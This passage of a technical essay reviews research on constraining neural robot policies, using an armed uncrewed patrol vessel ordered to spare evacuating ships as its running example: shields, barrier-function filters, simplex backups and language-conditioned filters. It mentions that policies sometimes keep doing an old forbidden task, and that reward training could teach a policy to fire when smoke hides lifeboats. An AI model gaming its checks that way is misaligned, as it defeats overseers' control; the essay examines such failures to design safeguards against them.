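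*ReSteer* reports a similar weakness when the instruction changes at many different points during a task. Three policies that each completed over 90% of the tasks in the same scene carried out a new mid-task instruction only 25% to 40% of the time, and they did worse when the change came later. Each training recording follows one instruction from beginning to end, so once the arm is well on its way to the oven door, a policy can infer the task from the arm's position, much as it can from a familiar scene.

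The remedy is to create the missing recordings with software. It finds moments when the instruction has little influence on the action, joins each to a matching moment in a recording of another task, and labels the result with the new instruction. In a real kitchen scene, this raised the success rate for mid-task switches from 33% to 73%. The exact gain is uncertain because the individual switches listed in the paper average 40% and 84% instead.

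In a separate exploratory test, Pakdamansavoji revised the instructions instead of the scene and found a much smaller loss. The benchmark specifies 298 such cases, but each policy ran only 30, and the revision could be applied in 230 of the 300 runs. The policies completed the new task 9.4 percentage points less often when the instruction changed mid-movement than when they had it from the start (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4). No single policy showed a significant effect.

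The revised instruction always came just before the grasp, while the arm was still free. CALVIN's chained tasks also require a policy to start each instruction from wherever the previous one left the arm. Either might explain why these policies did better than those in the LIBERO tests.

For a restraint, the more useful figure is how often the robot did the old task anyway. It did so in 9 of the 230 runs with a mid-movement revision, or about 4%, and in 3 of the 230 runs that had the revised instruction from the start. In most failures, the robot attempted the new task and did it wrong. If the old task had been an attack, most failures would have harmed nobody, but the robot would still have carried out nine attacks.

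### Does looking more often help?

Queued actions delay a policy's response to anything new, but replanning more often did not eliminate the drop in success after a mid-task change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues varied how many actions four policies carried out before replanning, from 2 to 16. At every setting, success after a change stayed 11.1 to 23.0 points below success without one. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded after a change in 39.2% of cases when it replanned every 16 actions, but in only 10.8% when it replanned every two.

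Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, offer an explanation based on experiments with $\pi_{0.5}$ and moving objects. They compared two versions of the policy on a conveyor-belt task. One did best when it replanned every 5 actions and the other every 15. The second version barely moved in the first few steps of each chunk of actions. If it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and never sped up.

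How the computation was scheduled mattered at least as much. When the robot stopped to wait for each new chunk, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 20% of trials with ten actions per chunk. Methods that computed the next chunk while the robot carried out the current one reached 60% to 75%. Smooth joins between chunks also helped more than faster computation alone. The real-robot comparisons used only 15 to 20 trials per setting, too few to make small differences meaningful, but the differences here are large.

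Li, Han and colleagues also tried letting the policy replan early when its predicted actions were uncertain. This never worked better than replanning at the best fixed interval. The policy may be uncertain because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help it choose, and it may be confident just as the object is about to move. On a patrol vessel with the same trigger, the policy could still be confident in its attack as the first boat touches the water, and so would not replan. A change in the scene, such as boats appearing beside the target, would be a better reason to replan than the policy's uncertainty.

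### A prohibition that lies dormant

None of these studies tests a prohibition that is given once, stays irrelevant for hours, and then applies during fast motion, which is the case that matters most for a standing order. NegaBench's prohibitions apply immediately, and its episodes end after at most 300 actions, whereas a six-hour patrol at 200 Hz takes 4.32 million. *ReSteer* and SwitchVLA deliver each new instruction at the moment it should take effect. The fast conveyor belt moved at only 5 centimetres a second, while the vessel travels at about 20 metres a second.

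Nobody can estimate the answer by combining the published success rates either, because a policy might obey a prohibition given at the start and switch tasks well when told to, yet still fail to recognize that an earlier prohibition applies to a new event.

Software can supply the order to the policy at every step, so the policy need not remember it. The greater difficulty is again that training rarely rewards a policy for using the order. If an evacuation changes the correct action for only 30 seconds of a six-hour patrol, a policy that ignores the order still acts correctly in about 99.9% of steps, and the remaining steps come when the vessel has already committed to an approach.

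A designer could have a fast detector replace "intercept that ship" with "turn away and hold fire" when it finds signs of an evacuation, so that the policy doesn't have to connect the order with the event itself. The policy would then have to switch to a new, explicit command, and *ReSteer* and SwitchVLA show that training can improve how policies handle such switches. But the policy might still carry on with the old task, as happened in a few CALVIN-MAX runs, so the decision to fire needs a control that the policy cannot override.

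## Can a separate checker block forbidden actions in time?

A checker can block a forbidden shot within a single 5-millisecond step, because engineers can do most of the computing before the mission. Shots that become forbidden only after the vessel has fired them are harder to prevent, because the checker has to block actions that could lead to a breach. To do that, it needs a model of what the other ship might do next.

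### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

The basic arrangement is the *simplex architecture*, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) came out. *S3A* (2012) gives its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The architecture pairs a complex controller that does the job well, but that nobody has proved safe, with a simpler backup that performs less well but keeps the system safe. A decision module monitors the system and the complex controller's commands, and switches to the backup if a command could lead to danger.

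*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case on US F-16 fighters, where the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

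The backup in Auto GCAS is one fixed manoeuvre that engineers verified beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace that verification, so even the backup can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in designs of this kind, the backup only proposes paths, and a monitor checks that they are safe. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

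Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this happens once the system is safe and stable. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a *latched* system, which stays with the backup until a separate release condition is met. The patrol vessel needs a latched system, with holding fire as the backup and an officer's clearance as the release condition.

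### Finding the safe states in advance

A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A checker that intervenes only when the next action would take the car over it is too late to prevent the fall.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute before the policy runs which states it must avoid to be sure of keeping a rule. They write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) and combine it with a coarse model of what could happen after each action. The result is a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move the model allows. Software marks the states where the rule is already broken, then marks any state from which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can keep the rule forever.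 At run time, the shield allows an action only if every possible result stays inside that region.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least 3 seconds. Up to 6 litres may therefore flow in before the valve can close, perhaps with none flowing out. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

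The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it isn't permitted. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training and was never designed to have a shield.

### The last safe moment to fire

Firing a munition that nobody can recall is a commitment like opening the valve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the munition takes 15 seconds to reach the ship and the crew needs at least 20 seconds between the first visible sign of an evacuation and the first person leaving. In each 5-second step of the model, the crew either stays at the same stage or moves one stage closer to leaving. A hit on an evacuating ship breaks the order.

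| Time to impact | Boats stowed | Boats swung out | Boats lowered | Crew at the boats | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (impact) | safe | safe | safe | safe | order broken |
| 5 s | safe | safe | safe | too late | too late |
| 10 s | safe | safe | too late | too late | too late |
| 15 s (firing) | safe | too late | too late | too late | too late |

The software fills in the table from the top. If the crew is at the boats 5 seconds before impact, people may be leaving by the time the munition arrives, and the vessel can do nothing about it. Repeating this reasoning row by row gives the bottom row, where the vessel may fire only while the boats are stowed. The last safe moment to fire is just before the crew starts to swing out the boats, even though nobody will leave the ship for at least another 20 seconds. At run time, the shield only looks up one cell. It blocks the shot at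 the burning ship because people are already climbing down.

The table assumes that the vessel's information is current. More generally, the vessel may fire only if

$$T_{\text{flight}} + T_{\text{delay}} < T_{\text{warning}}$$

where $T_{\text{delay}}$ is the age of the latest information about the ship and $T_{\text{warning}}$ is the shortest possible time between the first sign and the evacuation. Here the information must be less than 5 seconds old, which even a slow reasoner can manage.

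If people might jump overboard without warning, $T_{\text{warning}}$ is zero and the shield never allows a shot. The shield permits firing only because someone has assumed a minimum warning time. The commander should know the assumed time, since it determines how much risk the people on the other ship bear.

The vessel has more freedom if its munition can turn away on command. If the munition accepts that command until 5 seconds before impact, the vessel could fire at any stage before the evacuation begins and divert the munition if the crew reaches the boats. This requires a working radio link. If the enemy might jam the link, the model has to include jamming as a possible move, and the original table applies again.

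### Correcting the steering

Steering and speed vary continuously, and engineers often limit them with a control barrier function, $h(x)$. It is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

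Suppose the patrol vessel has to stay at least 200 metres from any lifeboat. If it is $d$ metres away and heading straight for the lifeboat at speed $v$, then $h = d - 200$ and $dh/dt = -v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 200)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, the limit is 40 metres a second at a distance of 600 metres, so the vessel can continue at 20.6 metres a second. At 300 metres, the limit falls to 10 metres a second.

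To apply the condition, a filter finds the permitted command closest to the policy's own command, $u_{\text{policy}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $f$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ describes the effect of the controls, so the left side of the condition is $dh/dt$. If the policy commands 20.6 metres a second at 300 metres, the filter reduces it to 10. At 500 metres the filter does not change the command.

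The calculation is fast because $x$ is fixed at each step, which makes the condition linear in $u$. As *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes, the calculation is then a convex quadratic program, a problem with a single lowest point that standard software finds reliably. With only two unknowns, such as rudder and throttle, an ordinary processor solves it in well under a millisecond. The size of the policy's neural network doesn't affect this time. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), combining safety conditions and performance goals in one program.

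The example so far assumes that the vessel can change speed instantly. But the filter would start to slow it at about 406 metres and would need it to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. If the vessel can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, no throttle setting meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that these programs may have no solution when safety conflicts with the machinery's limits, and give tests for finding such conflicts in simple systems.

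The designer can avoid this by including the stopping distance in $h$:

$$h = d - 200 - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the strongest braking available. At 20.6 metres a second and $b = 0.5$, the vessel needs about 424 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 624 metres from the lifeboats. In the running example it is only 600 metres away. It has not broken the rule yet, but braking alone can no longer prevent it from doing so. The vessel might still avoid the lifeboats by turning.

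### Orders that change during the mission

Alshiekh and colleagues took 2 seconds or less to build each of their shields for the tank, a simulated car and two small grid worlds. But the tank's game had only 602 states. A model of a strait with 100 by 100 positions, 20 speeds and 36 headings has 7.2 million states before it includes any other ship. The software also has to recompute this kind of shield from scratch whenever the commander adds an order.

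In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead build one shield for each basic rule beforehand and combine the relevant ones at run time. For ten possible orders, engineers would prepare ten shields rather than one for each of the 1,024 combinations. The software first keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then removes those that could lead to a dead end. For instance, if one order permits only a left turn at some point and another permits only a right turn, the vessel must never reach that point.

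Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that could see only nearby obstacles. Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes with the coarsest model and 19 minutes with the finest. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than rebuilding them from scratch. The robot's control step was 0.1 seconds, so a real robot could not adapt its shield at every step if adapting took seconds. A commander's orders change far less often, so a delay of a few seconds would usually be acceptable.

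The old shield stays in force until the new one is ready, or if the robot is in a state that the new one doesn't cover. This keeps the robot safe because the old shield treats everything out of sight as an obstacle, and the obstacles don't move. But when the commander restricts firing, the old shield would still allow the shots that the new order forbids. The vessel should therefore hold fire from the moment the order arrives until the new shield takes over. If a munition is already in the air, the new shield may come too late to prevent a breach.

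All these rules forbid something. An order such as "eventually report every evacuation to the captain" requires an action instead, so blocking forbidden actions is not enough to enforce it. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce such orders by gradually changing the odds of a partly random policy. Their shield sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. Each time the policy passes up a chance to take a required action $a$, the shield gives that action more weight:

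$$\mu'(a) = \mu(a) + \gamma n$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the policy's own probability for the action, $n$ is the number of missed chances and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the shield intervenes. Suppose the policy reports with a probability of 0.01 at each step, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. After ten missed chances, the weight is 0.51. Once the software has rescaled all the weights to add up to 1, the probability of reporting is 0.34. It keeps rising, and a cut-off removes options that have become very unlikely, so the policy has to report eventually. An operator can raise $\gamma$ during the mission if the report becomes urgent.

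Anand and colleagues tested this in 383 random grid worlds, where a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep returning to a particular area. For a similar reward, the shielded robot returned far more often than one whose policy only had added randomness. Raising $\gamma$ led to more visits and less reward. Their software can add new rules of this kind at run time if the robot can still satisfy all of them together. They consider this a reasonable assumption for most robots because they can retrace their steps, but a vessel cannot undo a shot.

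### Repairing rules that conflict

A shield may also meet a situation that its rules treat as impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, because the pump might ignite the gas. The original rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. The patrol vessel's orders to defend the tanker and to spare evacuating ships could conflict in the same way.

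The software detects the false assumption, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to match what has happened. If the rules are still impossible to satisfy, it weakens them too. In the mine, it dropped the requirement to pump while methane is present. The software then builds a new shield.

When the assumption failed in tests, agents with a fixed shield had a success rate of 0%, while agents with the repairing shield reached 100% and earned a similar reward. Results were much the same in Seaquest, a submarine video game, when the researchers made the oxygen run out faster than the shield's model assumed. However, the researchers counted an agent as successful if it satisfied the *repaired* rules. That measure makes sense for the pump, but software that rewrote "do not engage evacuating vessels" to allow an attack could also score 100%.

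On the vessel, software could safely detect the conflict and hold fire, leaving the commander to choose between the rules. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that repairing the rules can become a bottleneck when they are long or need repair often.

### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any event that the model excludes as a win for the controller, so the proof does not cover them. If the model assumes that a crew needs 20 seconds to get off the ship, and a frightened crew does it in 10, the shield may allow a shot that kills people in the boats, and its log will show no error. A more pessimistic model would reduce this risk but block more shots.

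The shield also needs correct predicates. If it uses the same detector as the policy, it misses the same evacuations and lets the resulting attacks through. A separate detector would help. If each detector missed 10% of evacuations and their failures were independent, only about 1% of evacuations would get past both. The failures may not be independent, though, because smoke could easily blind two cameras at once.

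The checker must also have a safe action to substitute for a forbidden one. Holding fire is nearly always possible, which makes firing easier to control than steering. In a crowded strait, a turn away from lifeboats might put the vessel on course for a ferry. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. A commander would have to set similar priorities for the vessel.

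The checker itself has to keep working. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the backup run correctly in every control cycle. *S3A* notes that some designs put both on a separate chip so that a fault in the main computer doesn't stop them. Speeding up the checker can also weaken its guarantee. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster version of its filter that relies on machine learning, but the guarantee covers only the exact version, and only for disturbances up to a known size.

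If a system that supports Auto GCAS fails, Auto GCAS disengages and the pilot keeps flying. An uncrewed vessel has no pilot, so a failed checker should leave the vessel's gun unable to fire. One way to ensure this is to let the gun fire only while it receives a fresh permission signal from the checker.

### Freezing and lost performance

A common objection to shields is that they can stop a system from doing anything useful. Corsi and colleagues report that their robot sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known problem with shielding. Barrier functions can cause this too. If the patrol vessel is trying to reach a tanker directly behind a group of lifeboats, the policy steers straight ahead, and the closest permitted command may be to slow down without turning. The vessel then stops 200 metres from the lifeboats and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* analyses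 these unwanted stopping points and paths that loop forever. The usual remedy is to have a planner send the vessel around the obstacle, so that the filter only has to correct small errors.

A shield's effect on performance varies widely. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they did better. But these agents learned with the shield in place, in tasks where it often kept them from crashing. In the mine-pump tests, the repairing shield overrode the agent in 19% of steps, and the agent's losses were about 14% higher than without a shield. In Seaquest, agents with that shield averaged 59 points under the changed conditions. Two methods that use constrained training instead of a shield also kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but scored only 20 and 22.

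Anand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough $\gamma$ keeps the loss of reward as small as the designer likes. One condition is that the system can still satisfy the rule from every state, which isn't true once a munition is in the air. No general result could guarantee a small loss for every prohibition, because a policy that earns much of its reward by attacking evacuating ships will lose much of it under any shield that stops those attacks.

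The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

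They could do so because Auto GCAS has an off switch, which helped pilots to trust it. But a pilot who turns it off mainly risks their own life, whereas a commander who turns off the vessel's shield endangers the people in the lifeboats. It would be reasonable to require two people to agree before the shield can be turned off, as Arkin and colleagues' governor does for changes to the rules it takes from the laws of war.

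## Can such a checker take orders in ordinary language?

A shield needs its rule as a formula or a function, but a commander gives orders in words. Some researchers have a language model translate the order once, into settings for a conventional filter. Others train a filter that takes the order itself as an input. Both approaches have enforced simple orders, though their reliability differed greatly. But those orders concern where a robot goes, how fast it moves and what it touches, whereas "do not engage evacuating vessels" depends on what the people on another ship are doing.

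### Translating the order into a form

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a translating system for a wheeled robot that drives among furniture. It works as follows:

1. When a person gives an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4o fills in a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object it concerns, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. If the instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another one, the model asks the person to clarify.
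2. One vision model finds the named object in the camera image but draws its edges roughly. Another draws accurate outlines without naming anything. The software keeps the outlines that overlap the named region, adds depth measurements and builds a lasting map of the object.
3. The software turns each form into a function that is positive while the robot complies.
4. At every control step, the filter simulates the policy's command a short way ahead and lets it through if the path stays safe. Otherwise it substitutes the safest of the command sequences it has sampled, 50 in each of two rounds.

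On the patrol vessel, "be careful near the lifeboats" might become

$$l = \max(d - 200,\; 2 - v)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest lifeboat in metres and $v$ is the vessel's speed in metres a second. The function is positive if the vessel is either more than 200 metres away or slower than 2 metres a second. To enforce several rules at once, the filter uses the smallest of their values.

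The language model runs only when a new instruction arrives, so it doesn't slow the control loop. The filter takes 2 milliseconds per step on average. A smoother version, which searches for the safe command closest to the policy's own, averages 10 milliseconds.

In simulation, the robot kept the rule in every run when told to stay out of an area, not to go beneath something or to keep its distance. It kept speed rules in 93% of runs. It both kept the rule and reached its goal in 92% of runs with rules about going beneath objects, 90% with speed rules and 60% with vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", which were tested in only ten runs. In many of the failed runs, the robot ran out of time because the software had marked too much floor as forbidden or the filter kept overriding the policy.

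In 60 attempts covering only 12 different instructions, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times, which is the right response when in doubt. A commander can also read the completed form before it takes effect.

The simulator supplied exact positions, and only the robot moved. Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, since the filter simulates only a short way ahead and samples commands at random. They rely on the robot being able to stop within a few steps. The patrol vessel needs about 41 seconds to stop from forty knots when braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, so its filter would have to simulate at least that far ahead.

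### Training a filter on the sentence itself

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, do without the form. Their filter builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the best safety margin that a system can maintain from each state. If $h(s)$ is the margin now, negative when the rule is broken, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, then

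$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin along the best available path. If a vessel must stay at least 200 metres from a lifeboat and is now 300 metres away, its present margin is 100 metres. If it can no longer stop or turn in time, $V$ is already negative.

An exact solution would prove which states are safe, provided the model of the system is right. But exact methods need a simple, known system. For camera images, researchers instead train a network, called a critic, to estimate the value, and this estimate doesn't prove that a state is safe.

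Here the vision-language part of the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ processes two camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter averages the output into 2,048 numbers. The critic estimates the safety margin from these numbers and the proposed action. If the margin is too small, the filter draws 100 or more alternative actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original.

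Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter in simulation, where software could calculate $h$ from exact object positions. They then tested it from camera images in 50 scenes per task:

| Task | Rule kept: no filter | Rule kept: with filter | Task done: no filter | Task done: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block, avoiding named objects | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table, avoiding named objects | 16% | 28% | 62% | 6% |
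| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks in a given order | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

(The wiping figures for "task done" are the average share of dirt removed. The stacking scores without a filter are zero by design, because the basic controller always reached for a wrong block first.)

These rates are far too low for an order that lives depend on, and better cameras alone wouldn't raise them enough. When the researchers gave the filter exact object positions instead of images, the arm still hit a named object in 46% of the block-moving runs and 48% of the wiping runs.

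The filter did respond to the sentence. In another test, each scene held one object that the sentence told the arm to avoid and one that it didn't mention, and the basic controller drove the arm towards each in turn. With the block-moving filter, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the other in 74%. With objects that weren't in the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared. New block colours caused less trouble. With them, the arm still followed the right order in 82% of runs with three blocks, though with four blocks the figure fell from 64% to 44%.

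When the sentence asked for a "cube" of a certain colour and the scene held only cylinders of the new colours, the arm kept to the right order by colour in 64% of runs. Such a loose match may help in a kitchen, but on a patrol vessel it could mean protecting the wrong ship.

The filter is also slow. Processing the images and the sentence takes about 42 milliseconds, and comparing alternative actions brings the total to about 220 milliseconds, or 44 steps of a 200 Hz controller. Even the arm's 20 Hz controller allows only 50 milliseconds per step, so the simulator waited for the filter. A version that doesn't compare alternatives takes 43 milliseconds.

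The form is a better choice than the learned filter for a restraint on force. It can hold only rules that fit its fields, but a person can see when a rule doesn't fit. The filter accepts any sentence, including kinds it never trained on, and gives no sign that it can't enforce them.

### Filters added to existing robot policies

Several recent filters use a fixed rule, roughly "don't hit things", and only have to identify which things to avoid. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model receives the scene and the robot's task and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that obstacle, depth cameras measure it, and software encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A control barrier function then keeps the robot's gripper, enclosed in another ellipsoid, from touching it. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step.

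Across 1,600 simulated episodes, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 17.1% without the filter and 68.9% with it. Its task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids enclose what they should. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to cases where these conditions weren't met. The filter also doesn't stop the rest of the arm from hitting obstacles.

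VLSA fits its ellipsoid once, at the start, which fails if the object moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) update the obstacles at every step without calling a large model to identify them. They found that one small part of $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention reliably indicates which object the arm is about to approach. Their filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts nothing. The whole check takes 49.3 milliseconds, just within the arm's 50-millisecond limit.

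Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, keep VLSA's way of finding the obstacle but track its movement in the video and guard the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. The barrier calculation takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The table shows results for $\pi_{0.5}$ before and after adding each filter. The VLSA figures come from a rerun by Agarwal and Raghunathan, and the attention-guided figures are averages over four groups of tasks:

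| Filter and test | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA, still objects | 83.4% → 30.8% | 60.0% → 64.9% | 15.1% → 49.8% |
| Attention-guided, moving objects | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Multi-link, moving objects | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

All three remove more than half of the collisions with little or no harm to task performance, but the robot still collides in more than a quarter of episodes. Some of these collisions are slight, since Agarwal and Raghunathan count any episode in which the object moves more than a millimetre. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving objects, a filter that kept using the obstacle's initial position hardly helped, and the robot collided in 70.8% of episodes.

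Two details of the multi-link filter would matter on a weapon. In 6 of 624 episodes, the language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead of the right one. When the filter's calculation has no solution, the software carries out the policy's original command. That may be tolerable for a robot arm at a table, but a gun should hold fire.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of rules, in simulated tasks that include moving obstacles, human hands holding objects, and limits on how hard the gripper may press. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on recordings of safe behaviour. The best, $\pi_{0.5}$, finished without breaking a rule in 35% to 89% of trials, depending on the tasks. Most of its failures among table-top obstacles weren't collisions. In the easiest of those tasks, it succeeded in 58% of trials and collided in 2.7%.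 For real robots, they add a barrier-function filter that corrects each action chunk after the policy produces it.

### What a distance rule leaves out

Suppose the commander's order is entered in the form as a rule to stay at least 200 metres from any "evacuating vessel". The patrol vessel could then fire at the burning ship from 600 metres without breaking the rule, but it could not come alongside to pick up survivors. The rule fails to capture the order because the form restricts where the patrol vessel goes, not what it may do to another ship.

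The attention-guided filter has a worse problem because it exempts whatever the policy is heading for. On the patrol vessel, it would protect every ship except the one under attack. A designer could instead compare the ship that the policy is attending to with a list of protected ships. That might give a warning before the gun is aimed, although nobody has shown that the attention signal works outside table-top tasks.

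Feng and colleagues point out that developers can add fields to their form. For the standing order, it would need at least these:

- **Forbidden action:** engage
- **Target:** any vessel
- **Condition:** the vessel is evacuating
- **Ends when:** an officer clears the vessel

A current language model could probably fill this in, and enforcing it would take a computer almost no time. The difficulty is recognizing when the condition is met. A general vision model can find a standing desk by name because a single image is enough to identify one. But an evacuation unfolds over several minutes, and a single image of small boats beside a warship could equally show a boarding party. The map of objects would have to record each ship's status as well as its position, and keep that status when smoke hides the boats. None of these filters does this. The multi-link filter, for example, tracks an object's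 position but never rechecks what is happening to it.

A vision-language model could judge the condition, but the available evidence suggests that current models do this poorly. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven models images from a robot's cameras and asked whether the robot was breaking a rule, such as touching or toppling an object it should avoid. The most accurate overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and correctly cleared 95.2% of the images without one. Another model caught 85.6% of violations but raised false alarms on 64.4% of the harmless images. Two never reported a violation. Newer models may do better, and a video contains more information than a still image, but a shield that missed 44% of evacuations would be nearly useless.

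Cui and colleagues ran a related test of whether a model can recognise a dangerous request from an image and an instruction. Two models built for robots refused 80% and 56% of openly malicious requests, but only 20% and 36% of those with a hidden hazard. Both results are reasons to train a dedicated detector for evacuations, as armed forces would for any other target characteristic, and to use the language model only to connect the order to that detector.

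### Corrections lead the policy into unfamiliar situations

A filter may keep a robot safe but leave it unable to do its job. When VLSA lifts an arm over an obstacle, the arm may end up higher than it ever was in the training recordings, and the policy may then behave erratically.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm with an obstacle always in its direct path. Without a filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ put a sponge in a basket in 30% of attempts and hit the obstacle every time. With a VLSA-style filter, it never hit the obstacle but completed the task in only 5% of attempts.

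Their remedy, InteR-VLA, is to vary the training recordings. Each policy trained on 200 recordings per task. In one version, most of them showed a person doing the task by curved or sideways paths with no obstacle in the way. In another, they showed a person going over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 attempts that succeeded without a collision, all with the filter on:

| Training recordings | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
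|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter was still needed after the better training. When Huang and colleagues turned it off in the sponge task, the two improved versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of attempts, and in 50% and 35% with unfamiliar obstacles. With the filter on, both versions reached 100%.

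The patrol vessel would face the same problem after a refused shot. If every training run that brought it within 300 metres of a hostile ship ended in an attack, the policy would have no examples of what to do when a shot is blocked. It might circle the lifeboats, or it might keep trying to fire, giving the checker 200 chances a second to make a mistake. The trainer should therefore include many runs in which the vessel approaches, doesn't fire, and then does something useful, such as standing off or returning to patrol.

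InteR-VLA is trained by imitation. Training by reward with the shield switched on adds a risk. If the only forbidden shots that succeed are the ones the shield fails to block, the policy may learn to fire when smoke hides the boats. The simulator records which ships are really evacuating, so the trainer can penalise those shots too.

### The plan may be old when the checker sees it

A policy that plans in chunks adds another difficulty. If a filter checks a half-second chunk only once, before it begins, the check is half a second old by the last action. At forty knots, the vessel has moved about 10 metres in that time, and the first lifeboat may have reached the water.

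The chunk itself also starts from an old image, because the vessel keeps moving while the policy computes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, use the mathematics of barrier functions to join such chunks smoothly. Their method, FreeBar, works with policies that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several passes. At each pass, it measures how far the new chunk is from what remains of the old one:

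$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,\|x_i - \bar{a}_i\|^2$$

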